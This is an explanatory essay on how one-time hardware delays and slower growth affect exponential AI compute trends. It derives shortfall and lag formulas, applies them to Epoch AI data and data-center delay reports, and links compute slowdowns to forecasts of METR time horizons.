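# One-time delays and slower growth in exponential compute trends

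## Levels, growth rates and lags in compute trends

In artificial intelligence, compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train and run AI models, and by extension the hardware that does it. Nearly all of this arithmetic happens on accelerators, specialised chips that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010. The largest machines that train these models have more than 100,000 chips and draw as much power as a medium-sized city.

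Forecasts of AI progress often extend a growth rate of this kind into the coming years. But chips, buildings and grid connections can all arrive late, which puts compute below its previous path. The shortfall may vanish once the late hardware arrives. It may persist, with compute running a fixed time behind its old path. Or it may widen every year because growth has slowed. Words like "delay" and "behind schedule" cover all three cases. If the first delivery comes six months late, compute three years later can be back on its old path or seven eighths below it, depending on the case.

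### Exponential growth on a log scale

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over every equal stretch of time. The multiple per year, the doubling time, and the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year are equivalent measures of its growth rate, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For example, a quantity that grows 4x a year doubles every six months. Since the base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.602, it grows by 0.602 OOMs a year and takes about 20 months to increase tenfold (author's arithmetic).

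If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it stands at

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g.

The second formula describes a straight line, which is why growth by a constant multiple each year looks straight on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. The line's starting height depends on C₀, and its slope depends only on g. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* plots the largest known training runs since 2010 this way, with each vertical unit standing for a tenfold increase. On an ordinary axis, the early growth is hard to see. After five years at 4x a year, compute has reached 1,024 times its starting level, and the sixteenfold growth of the first two years fills less than 2% of the chart's height (author's arithmetic).

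In this section, the trend is the exponential path that compute followed before any delay. Actual compute can depart from it permanently in two ways. In a level shift, compute stays at a constant fraction of the trend, such as half, from some date on. Halving subtracts 0.301 from the base-10 logarithm of compute, so the line on a log plot drops and then runs parallel to the trend. In a growth-rate change, the yearly multiple falls, so the line becomes less steep and moves further from the trend over time.

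The vertical gap between the two lines shows the shortfall, which is the share of trend compute that is missing on a given date. The horizontal gap shows the lag, which is how much later the actual path reaches a given level of compute. Both stay constant if the lines are parallel and keep growing if the actual path has a shallower slope.

### One late doubling and what can follow it

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and plans to double it every six months, or 4x growth a year. New hardware is due in one batch at the end of each period. The first batch, 100 units due in month 6, arrives six months late. A delivery's slip is how late it arrives.

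In the mildest case, the 100 late units arrive in month 12 along with the 200 already due then, and the developer has 400 units, as planned. This is a catch-up, because compute has returned to its original trend.

If every later delivery also slips by six months, the developer reaches 200 units in month 12 and 400 in month 18. This is a level shift with a constant lag, because compute still quadruples every year but reaches each level six months after the planned date.

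In the worst case, each doubling takes a year instead of the planned six months. The developer reaches 200 units in month 12 and 400 in month 24. Growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, and the lag behind the plan increases with each doubling, from six months at 200 units to twelve at 400 and eighteen at 800.

| Month | Plan | Catch-up | Level shift | Growth-rate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
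| 6 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 18 | 800 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| 24 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |
| 36 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 800 |

*Units of compute at the end of each month, after any delivery. Author's arithmetic, assuming that hardware arrives in whole batches and that none of it retires.*

"Every delivery is six months late" describes a level shift, while "every doubling takes six months longer" describes a change in growth rate, though the two sound similar. Under the level shift, each batch arrives six months after its original date. Under the growth-rate change, each batch's delay is six months longer than the last, so successive batches arrive 6, 12 and 18 months after their original dates. By month 36, the two paths differ by a factor of four.

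In month 6 the developer has 100 units in all three cases. In month 12 it has 200 units under both the level shift and the growth-rate change, and these two paths first differ in month 18. An observer who knows only that the first batch was late cannot tell which path compute is on.

The level shift is also easy to misread on a linear axis. The developer's shortfall is 50% of the plan in both month 6 and month 36, but it seems to get steadily worse because it grows from 100 units to 3,200.

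### Stock, additions and training compute

The developer's initial 100 units are a stock, meaning all the compute installed on a given date, while the batches are additions, meaning the compute delivered in a period. The research institute Epoch AI estimates worldwide additions from chip makers' sales. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator that came to market in 2022, by dividing each chip's maximum speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. These are peak specifications, and real workloads run slower.

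The stock of compute and the yearly additions to it can grow at different rates in the same year. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world stock triples during 2025, while additions grow by 2.7x over the year before. The two rates converge if additions settle at a steady growth rate. When a stock triples in a year, that year's additions equal twice its opening size. If additions then grow by 2.5x a year and no chips retire, the stock grows by 2.67x the next year and 2.56x the year after (author's arithmetic). Someone who says that world compute triples each year and someone who says it grows by 2.5x may therefore be describing the same market, one by its stock and the other by its additions.

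Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), whereas a stock is a capacity, measured in operations per second. Training compute depends on the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the length of the run. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is the one for xAI's model Grok 4, which used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

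### Current growth rates

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, dated November 5, 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Additions of AI chips worldwide have grown 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with 3.3x a year in an earlier fit to data from 2022 onward.

Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, though the growth comes in steps. The estimate is based on ten observations, and when the analysts randomly perturbed the data to mimic measurement error, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year.

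The best record of one developer's capacity comes from OpenAI. Its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports compute of 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so computing capacity grew faster than power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the ends of those years, growth of about 4x a year.

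| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 2024 and 2025 | about 4x | 6 months | 0.60 |
| Largest single data center | since August 2024 | 3.3x | 7 months | 0.52 |
| World stock of AI chips | 2025 | about 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| World additions of AI chips | since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months | 0.40 |

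*Growth rates from Epoch AI. The author converted them to OOMs for OpenAI, the largest data center and the world stock, and to doubling times for OpenAI and the world stock.*

### Fourfold growth as a working rate

A rate of 4x a year is sensible for working through delays because several of these series grow at close to that rate, though none matches it exactly. OpenAI's capacity grew by close to 4x in both years on record. The longest training-compute series, which covers notable models since 2010, grew 4.1x a year. In a study of data to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that growth among the ten largest models was 4.2x a year after 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. It recommended 4x to 5x a year as a baseline for future growth, before allowing for bottlenecks.

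The same study checked the rate against known models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train. Growth of 4x a year from there predicts 1×10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4×10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for those two models are 2×10²⁵ and 5×10²⁵. Growth of 5x a year predicts 3×10²⁵ and 8×10²⁵, so 4x is slightly low and 5x slightly high. The 4x rate is also convenient because it means that compute doubles every six months.

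Growth of 4x a year is too fast to describe world chip supply. A few developers can increase their compute faster than the world stock grows only by taking a larger share of it, and that share is limited. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading companies that together hold 20% of world compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can keep growing 4x a year only if chip production speeds up.

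### Why a delay in one series may not reach another

Late hardware can affect one of these quantities without affecting another. Training compute has the most slack, because developers can make up for missing chips by training longer. A developer who planned a three-month run on 200 units but has only 100 can perform the same number of operations in six months, if it uses the chips equally well (author's arithmetic). The model then comes out three months late, but with the planned training compute. Epoch AI finds that training time at the frontier has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that the number of chips accounts for only about 40% to 48% of the growth in training compute. Developers may soon have less room to extend runs, since there are economic reasons to keep them under about nine months, and frontier runs would reach that length around 2027.

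A developer can also move compute between uses. In 2025, OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between serving users and R&D, and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company in that position could protect its next large model from a late delivery of compute by cutting experiments, though this would set back later models somewhat.

A company can also add computing capacity by renting it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. This raises Anthropic's capacity by that amount but doesn't change the world total. Conversely, when a single large campus is delayed, the record for the largest data center stays the same while the world total keeps growing, because chip makers continue to sell at their usual pace, mostly to other sites. Epoch AI's list of large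 data centers covers only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Delays in buildings and power are especially easy to miss because the world series counts chips when they are sold. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running on that date if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. Waiting an extra three months for a building or a grid connection would therefore have cut the world's working AI compute by 25% (author's arithmetic) without changing the sales figures.

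## What a fixed slip costs on a fourfold-per-year trend

A slip is fixed when every delivery of compute after some date arrives late by the same amount of time. On any later day, the developer has the compute it had planned to have that much earlier. A short formula gives the size of this level shift.

### The shortfall from a slip

Let the trend grow by a factor of r each year (g in the earlier growth formula), and let the slip be d years. Actual compute A(t) then equals the trend compute of d years before:

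A(t) = C(t − d) = C₀ × r^(t − d) = C(t) × r^(−d)

Dividing by C(t) leaves r^(−d), which is the share of trend compute that the developer has. The shortfall is the rest:

shortfall = 1 − r^(−d)

The date t cancels out, so the shortfall is the same on every date after the first late deliveries arrive. Before then, the developer's compute stops growing for d years, and the shortfall builds up to its full size.

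A six-month slip on a 4x-per-year trend multiplies compute by r^(−d) = 4^(−0.5) = 1/2. The developer has half the trend compute one year later and also ten years later. On a log scale, the slip subtracts d × log₁₀ r = 0.5 × 0.602 ≈ 0.30 OOM from compute.

| Slip | 2.5x a year | 4x a year | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 6 months | 37% | 50% | 55% |
| 12 months | 60% | 75% | 80% |
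| 24 months | 84% | 94% | 96% |

*Share of trend compute missing on every date after the slip has taken hold. Author's arithmetic, assuming that every delivery is late by the same time and that growth otherwise continues at the trend rate.*

The 2.5x column suits worldwide supply, since computing capacity grew 2.6x over a recent year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year between 2019 and 2025. The 4x column is close to OpenAI's past growth rate, and the 5x column is close to the growth rate of training compute for frontier language models.

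Successive slips compound. On a 4x-per-year trend, a three-month slip leaves 71% of trend compute, and a further three months leave 71% of that, or 50%. Shortfalls are easier to work with in orders of magnitude (OOMs) because they add. Each three-month slip adds 0.15 OOMs to the shortfall (author's arithmetic).

Uncertainty about the growth rate makes the shortfall uncertain too. If frontier training compute grows between 4x and 6x a year, which is Epoch AI's 90% interval, a six-month slip leaves it 50% to 59% below trend. The range is wider for a single developer. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the compute behind OpenAI's top models grew 5x a year between August 2017 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3x to 10x. At those extremes, the shortfall would be 42% or 68% (author's arithmetic). Because the lag is six months in every case, it is better to keep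 a known delay in months throughout a forecast and convert it into a share of compute only at the end.

The delay between a chip's sale and its first use offers a rough check on the formula. For a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents that triples every year, the formula gives 15.2 million in operation if chips are first used three months after sale, and 11.5 million if they are first used after six (author's arithmetic). Both results are within about 5% of the 16 million and 12 million that Epoch AI derived from actual sales, although sales didn't grow perfectly smoothly.

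The same arithmetic works in reverse when installation speeds up. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. On a 4x trend, a company that cuts its installation time by two months raises its working compute by 26% without buying more chips than planned (author's arithmetic).

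### Why "half the compute" and "six months late" are the same statement

The formula can also start from a shortfall and give the lag:

lag = ln(trend compute / actual compute) / ln r

Here ln is the natural logarithm, though any base gives the same answer. A developer with half the compute of a trend that grows fourfold per year is ln 2 / ln 4 years behind it, or half a year. One with three quarters of trend compute is 2.5 months behind, and one with a tenth is 20 months behind (author's arithmetic).

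On a trend of 4x per year, having half the compute is the same as being six months late. On a log plot, the first is the vertical gap between the lines and the second is the horizontal gap. The slope of the lines links the two, so the conversion depends on the growth rate. Half the compute means nine months late on a 2.5x trend and about five months late on a 5x trend.

Describing a slip as a share of compute leaves a very different impression from describing it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), especially over long periods. Epoch AI once extrapolated growth of about 4x a year in training compute and judged that runs of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, or four OOMs more. A six-month slip would halve the 2030 figure to 1×10²⁹ FLOP. The model would still have 5,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and the loss would be only 0.3 of the four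 OOMs (author's arithmetic).

The ratio and the lag stay constant, but the gap in chips grows as fast as the trend. Assuming smooth growth between Epoch AI's year-end estimates, OpenAI had about 199,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024 and 820,000 in mid-2025. If everything had come six months late, it would have had those amounts at the end of 2024 and 2025, instead of 386,000 and 1.74 million. The gap would have grown almost fivefold, from 187,000 to 923,000 H100-equivalents, while its share of planned capacity would have gone from 48% to 53% (author's arithmetic). The share changes slightly because OpenAI's growth was slightly below 4x in 2024 and above it in 2025.

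The inverse formula can also convert a compute gap between two companies into a time lag. xAI had 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate, or 35% of what OpenAI had. At 4x growth a year, xAI was nine months behind. The estimates are uncertain, and pairing the opposite ends of the two companies' 90% intervals gives a lag of five to twelve months (author's arithmetic).

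### Chip-time lost over two years

Training runs, experiments and answers to users all use chip-time, which is the number of chips multiplied by how long they work. A developer that ends a two-year period with half its planned chips may have done more or less than half its planned work, because the total depends on how long it had each chip.

Suppose that a developer starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents and plans to grow smoothly at 4x a year for two years. Growth halts for the first six months and then resumes at 4x. The planned chip-time is the area under the planned curve:

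(4² − 1) / ln 4 = 10.82 years' work by the initial stock

The actual chip-time has two parts. The initial stock works alone for half a year, and growth then continues for the remaining year and a half:

0.5 + (4^1.5 − 1) / ln 4 = 5.55 years' work by the initial stock

The developer therefore gets about 555,000 H100-years out of a planned 1.08 million, or 51%. For a period of T years that begins with a halt of d years, the share is

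[r^(T − d) − 1 + d × ln r] / (r^T − 1).

If a developer's stock of computing power grows fourfold per year, a six-month halt in that growth leaves the developer with 69% of the total computation it would otherwise have done in the first six months after the halt begins, 56% over the first year and 50% over three years (author's arithmetic, assuming that the developer uses all its chips all the time and retires none).

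The six-month halt itself accounts for only 4% of the chip-time lost over the two years, because the missing chips would have arrived gradually and added to a stock that was still small. The second year accounts for 82%, even though compute is by then growing at its full rate, because half of a much larger planned stock is missing throughout (author's arithmetic).

The loss depends heavily on whether the late hardware arrives all at once. If the developer returned to its original trend at the end of month 6, it would lose only 2% of the compute planned for the two years, because it could not recover the chip-time missed during the delay. If its compute stayed six months behind, it would lose 49%.

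Measured in time, the cumulative loss is about as long as the slip that caused it. With the halt, the developer completes the planned two years of work 5.6 months late, slightly less than six months because the initial stock keeps running during the halt (author's arithmetic).

### When only some deliveries are late

In practice some deliveries arrive on time. Suppose that a share w of all additions always arrives d years late, while the rest is punctual. If no chips retire, the stock consists of two parts: the punctual share of everything due by today, and the late share of everything that was due by d years ago. As a fraction of trend compute, this is

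(1 − w) + w × r^(−d),

and the shortfall is w × (1 − r^(−d)), or the shortfall from a full slip multiplied by the share that is late. The formula holds exactly from d years after the delays begin.

Suppose 40% of new capacity keeps arriving three months late on a 4x trend. If all of it were three months late, capacity would be 29% below trend, so the shortfall is 40% of that, or about 12%. Putting the remaining 88% into the inverse formula gives a lag of about 1.1 months. The lag hardly depends on the growth rate. It is also about 1.1 months at 2.5x and 5x, although the shortfall ranges from 8% at 2.5x to 13% at 5x (author's arithmetic).

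| Share of additions late | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7% (0.7 months) | 13% (1.2 months) | 19% (1.8 months) |
| 40% | 12% (1.1 months) | 20% (1.9 months) | 30% (3.1 months) |
| 50% | 15% (1.4 months) | 25% (2.5 months) | 38% (4.1 months) |
| 100% | 29% (3 months) | 50% (6 months) | 75% (12 months) |

*Shortfall on a 4x trend, with the lag in brackets. Author's arithmetic, assuming that the same share of every period's additions is late and that no chips retire.*

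When delays are short, compute lags the trend by about the average delay across all deliveries. If 40% of capacity arrives three months late, that average is 1.2 months. When delays are long, the lag is well below the average, because the shortfall can't exceed the share of capacity that is late. If 40% of every year's additions never arrived, compute would settle at 60% of trend, a lag of 4.4 months (author's arithmetic), but it would still quadruple every year. Growth slows only if the late share or the length of the delay keeps rising.

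All this assumes that deliveries keep arriving late. If only one batch is late, the shortfall closes when it arrives. On a 4x trend, a quarter's additions make up 29% of the stock at the end of that quarter. If 40% of one quarter's additions arrive three months late, the developer is therefore again 12% short on the day they are due. Over the next three months, punctual deliveries enlarge the stock and the shortfall shrinks to 8%, then falls to zero when the late batch arrives (author's arithmetic). If deliveries kept arriving late, the developer would be 12% short at the end of that second quarter and every quarter after it.

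Even a very large batch of chips is a modest share of the world's stock. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If the world stock grew 2.6x a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, it was roughly 41 million by the end of that third quarter. If the whole quarter's TPU shipment had come three months late, the stock would have been about 5% smaller until the chips arrived (author's arithmetic).

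### What the share of delayed projects leaves out

Press reports about late data centers usually give the share of projects that are behind schedule. To estimate the compute shortfall from that share, a reader also needs to know how late and how large the projects are, and whether later projects will be late too.

Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a case close to the 40% example, based on satellite images that the analytics company SynMax examined for the Financial Times. Major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others are expected to miss their deadlines by more than three months, though the companies deny any delays. However, the report's 40% is a share of construction sites, whereas w in the formula is a share of capacity.

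The share of sites that are late can differ greatly from the share of capacity that is late. In a hypothetical group of ten sites, six have 100 megawatts each and four have 350. If four of the small sites are three months late, 40% of the sites but only 20% of the capacity is delayed. On a 4x-per-year trend, a continuing delay of this kind reduces compute by 6%, a lag of about two weeks. If the four large sites are late instead, 70% of the capacity is delayed and the reduction is 21%, a lag of about two months (author's arithmetic, assuming equal compute per megawatt).

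Other reports leave out the length of the delay. In February 2026, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that as many as half of the world's data center projects due that year could face delays, citing the data company Sightline Climate. That would be true whether the delays lasted a month or a year. If half of projects means half of capacity, and half of all later capacity is late too, then on a 2.5x trend, which suits the world total, a one-month delay would reduce compute by about 4% and a one-year delay would reduce it by 30%. The corresponding lags are about two weeks and almost five months (author's arithmetic).

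Reports also mix up shares of projects and shares of capacity. Sightline Climate (2026) gives its figure for 2025 as 26% of expected capacity, while Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) gives the same 26% as a share of 110 projects. The two shares would be equal only if late and on-time projects were the same size on average.

Delays to multi-phase campuses can also look too large when an estimate counts the whole campus as due in one year. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a campus in San Marcos, Texas, where the developer Cloudburst plans 1.2 gigawatts in total, with only 50 megawatts due in 2026. Some public estimates count all 1.2 gigawatts as 2026 capacity, so a delay to the first phase appears 24 times as large as it is. All three writers work for SemiAnalysis, which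 sells its own data center forecasts and so has an interest in faulting its rivals, but the error is easy to check against the developer's stated plan.

Dated records of a single site show how long a delay lasted, which the headlines leave out. At a campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, the developer promised 25 megawatts by July 2025, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that the site reached 25 megawatts around October, about three months late, and 50 in January or February 2026, four or five months late. In mid-December it had roughly 25 megawatts running, which put it on course to miss its year-end target by 75%. A delay of a few months caused such a large shortfall because the schedule had capacity quadrupling in about half a year, far faster than any of the trends above.

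The delays in headlines are also relative to developers' plans, which may be well above the trend. Sightline Climate counted at least 16 gigawatts due in 2026. Nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025, which was a record according to Axios. If half of the 16 gigawatts slipped into 2027, the remaining 8 would still exceed the 2025 total by about a third (author's arithmetic).

A trend fitted to compute that actually came online already includes the usual delays. If 26% of capacity is normally six months late and the share rises to 50%, only the increase pushes compute below that trend. At growth of 2.5x a year, compute would settle about 10% below its previous path. Applying the formula to the full 50% would give 18%, but that assumes every earlier delivery was on time (author's arithmetic).

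## What a lower growth rate costs, and when it overtakes a slip

When growth itself slows, the shortfall is small at first but increases every year, unlike the constant shortfall from a fixed slip.

### The shortfall and the lag when growth slows

Suppose the trend grows by a factor of r a year, and at time zero actual growth falls to a factor of s. After t years the trend stands at C₀ × r^t and actual compute at C₀ × s^t. Actual compute is therefore (s/r)^t of the trend, and

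shortfall = 1 − (s/r)^t.

If growth falls from 4x to 3x a year, the ratio of compute to its original trend falls by a quarter each year. Compute is 25% below the trend after one year, 44% after two, 58% after three and 76% after five (author's arithmetic).

To find the lag, take a milestone that the trend would reach after T years, which means compute of C₀ × r^T. The slower path gets there when s^t equals r^T, or after T × ln r / ln s years. Subtracting the original T years leaves

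lag = T × (ln r / ln s − 1).

If growth falls from 4x to 3x, every milestone takes 26% longer to reach, because ln 4 / ln 3 is 1.26. A milestone that was one year away at the old rate arrives about three months late, one five years away about 1.3 years late, and one ten years away about 2.6 years late (author's arithmetic).

The formula uses growth rates on a log scale, so slowing from 4x a year (0.602 OOMs) to 3x (0.477 OOMs) is a fall of 21%. Halving the growth rate on this scale means going from 4x to 2x a year, which doubles the wait for every milestone.

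Because the gap keeps widening, the length of a lag depends on which milestone it refers to. Five years after growth falls to 3x, compute is at the level the trend reached about a year earlier, but it needs another 1.3 years to reach the trend's level on that date (author's arithmetic).

### When slower growth overtakes a six-month slip

On a 4x trend, a six-month slip leaves half of trend compute. Growth of 3x leaves (3/4)^t of it, which is more than half at first. The two shortfalls are equal when (3/4)^t = 1/2, or after

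t = ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years.

Relative to the original trend, the slip lowers compute once, by 0.30 orders of magnitude (OOMs), while the lower growth rate lowers it by 0.125 OOMs every year. The reduction from the lower growth rate therefore reaches 0.30 OOMs after 2.4 years.

| Years | Trend, 4x a year | Six-month slip | Growth of 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
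| 3 | 64 | 32 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 128 | 81 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 512 | 243 |

*Compute as a multiple of its starting level. Author's arithmetic, assuming that growth after the slip continues at 4x a year.*

After two years, a developer with slower growth still has slightly more compute than one that suffered the slip. After four years, a developer on trend would have 256 times its starting compute. The developer with the slip would have 128 times, and the one with slower growth would have 81 times, or 32% of the trend level.

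For a slip of d years, the general formula for the crossing time is

t = d × ln r / ln(r/s).

The crossing time is proportional to the length of the slip. It also depends strongly on how far growth falls.

| Growth falls from 4x to | Overtakes a 3-month slip after | Overtakes a 6-month slip after | Overtakes a 12-month slip after | Lag at a five-year milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 2.6 years | 5.2 years | 10.4 years | 6 months |
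| 3x | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 4.8 years | 16 months |
| 2.5x | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 31 months |
| 2x | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 60 months |

*Author's arithmetic, assuming that growth falls at time zero and stays at the lower rate.*

The crossing comes later for the total computation a developer can do over a period. If the six-month slip begins with a halt in growth, the developer loses computation early, whereas if growth falls to 3x, most of the loss comes later. The total loss since time zero is larger under slower growth only after about 3.1 years (author's arithmetic).

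### Near forecasts and distant ones

A developer may suffer both problems, with a halt of d years followed by growth at the lower rate. The lags then add:

lag = d + T × (ln r / ln s − 1)

If compute growth halts for six months and also slows from 4x to 3x a year, a milestone one year out arrives about nine months late, with six of those months due to the halt. A milestone five years out arrives about 22 months late, with 16 of those months due to the slower growth (author's arithmetic).

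A forecast for next year therefore depends mainly on the slip, so delivery dates are the better thing to study. They help little with a forecast for five years from now, which depends mainly on the growth rate. If a forecaster expects annual growth of 3.5x and it is really 3x, the one-year milestone arrives less than two months later than forecast, and the ten-year milestone about a year and a half later (author's arithmetic).

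Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives an example of how large the distant lag can be. OpenAI's stock of compute, measured in dollars, was growing 2.2x a year in 2025. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times (the time from committing to a project to having its compute in use) to push that back to around 2035. Doubling the wait from five years to ten halves average growth on a log scale, here from 2.2x to about 1.5x a year (author's arithmetic).

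### From compute growth to AI capability

Delays in compute matter to most forecasters because they affect AI capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out the effect on one widely used measure, the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR found that the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

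Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a steady rate. R&D compute covers training runs and experiments but leaves out the compute that serves users. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two trends with a pair of equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. A is the quality of algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on training compute. The function F converts their product, effective compute, into a time horizon. More experimental compute speeds up algorithmic progress, and a positive β makes each further improvement harder to find.

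The growth rate of A × C is the sum of the growth rates of A and C. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε percent, then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A).

Dividing the equation for algorithms by A shows that their growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This fraction stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If they grow faster than that, the difficulty of finding new ideas (A^β) rises faster than the contribution from compute (E^λ), and growth slows to the long-run rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of any imbalance disappears within months, and they ignore the transition to the long-run rate.

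They also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute. Both then grow at the same rate, and the result is

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

Since the time horizon and R&D compute both grew at constant rates in the past, ε must have been constant too. That makes F a power law, and if it remains one, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Slower compute growth reduces horizon growth through both smaller training runs and slower algorithmic progress.

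These growth rates are on a log scale, so a fall in compute growth from 4x to 3x a year would slow horizon growth by 21% and lengthen its doubling time from 7 months to 8.8 months (author's arithmetic).

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

We can test whether ε is constant by plotting log horizon against log compute for models that share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute. If ε is constant, the plot should be a straight line, with the same slope in every model family.

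Whitfill and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. For Qwen, they inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

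The points level off somewhat at the largest sizes. This may be because Meta trained its Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same data, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models grew. The researchers adjusted for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute needed to reach the same training loss, according to a standard scaling formula. R² then rose to 0.949, with a slope of about 0.45.

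They describe the result as consistent with their theory but not decisive, and that seems right. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families. Combined with METR's data, the slope implies that algorithms improve by about 3.5x a year. This agrees with an earlier estimate by other researchers, but the agreement is weak support because the 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x (author's conversion from logarithms).

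### Why harder milestones slip more

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, reported in The Information's *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem* (2025), and assumed that computation per dollar would improve at its past rate. After 2030, they assumed compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

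As a result, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. A one-week horizon at the same reliability is delayed by two years. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years.

The difference comes from how much of the way to each milestone lies after the slowdown. If growth stays at r until year t₁ and only then falls to s, a milestone that the trend would reach in a later year T has a lag of

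(T − t₁) × (ln r / ln s − 1).

Milestones due before t₁ arrive on time. Models always reach a given task length at 50% reliability before they reach it at 80%, so more of the progress toward the 80% milestone falls in the slow period.

The published delays also show roughly how severe the assumed slowdown is. Going from one week to one month takes about two doublings, or 14 months at the old pace. Those two doublings add two years to the lag, so they must take about 38 months, and horizon growth has fallen to a little over a third of its old rate. The same slowdown would reduce compute growth from 4x a year to about 1.7x. If compute growth fell only to 3x a year at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the end of 2029 would be about six months late (author's arithmetic, from rounded dates).

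A pure level shift would delay all milestones equally. If training and experimental compute both ran six months late but kept growing at the old rate, the horizon would also return to its old growth rate. One-week and one-month horizons would each end up six months late, at either level of reliability. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would gradually settle 45% below its trend. At the measured slope, halving training compute cuts the horizon by about 27%, and the rest of the loss follows as reduced experiments delay algorithmic progress (author's arithmetic).

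The lag stays constant only if compute keeps growing. A LessWrong post, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a related model to compare two AI companies whose compute stops growing, one of which also loses 90% of its compute. The company with less compute progresses about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times, so it falls further behind with every milestone. If compute instead kept growing 4x a year after the same loss, it would stay 20 months behind its original trend (author's arithmetic).

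Diminishing returns to compute would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let the slope decline as compute grows, the fit to the Llama and Qwen data improved to an R² of 0.972, and the delay to the one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. They therefore regard their main results as a lower bound if returns diminish. That five-year difference shows how much the forecast depends on a slight curve in 30 data points.

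### Software progress without faster compute growth

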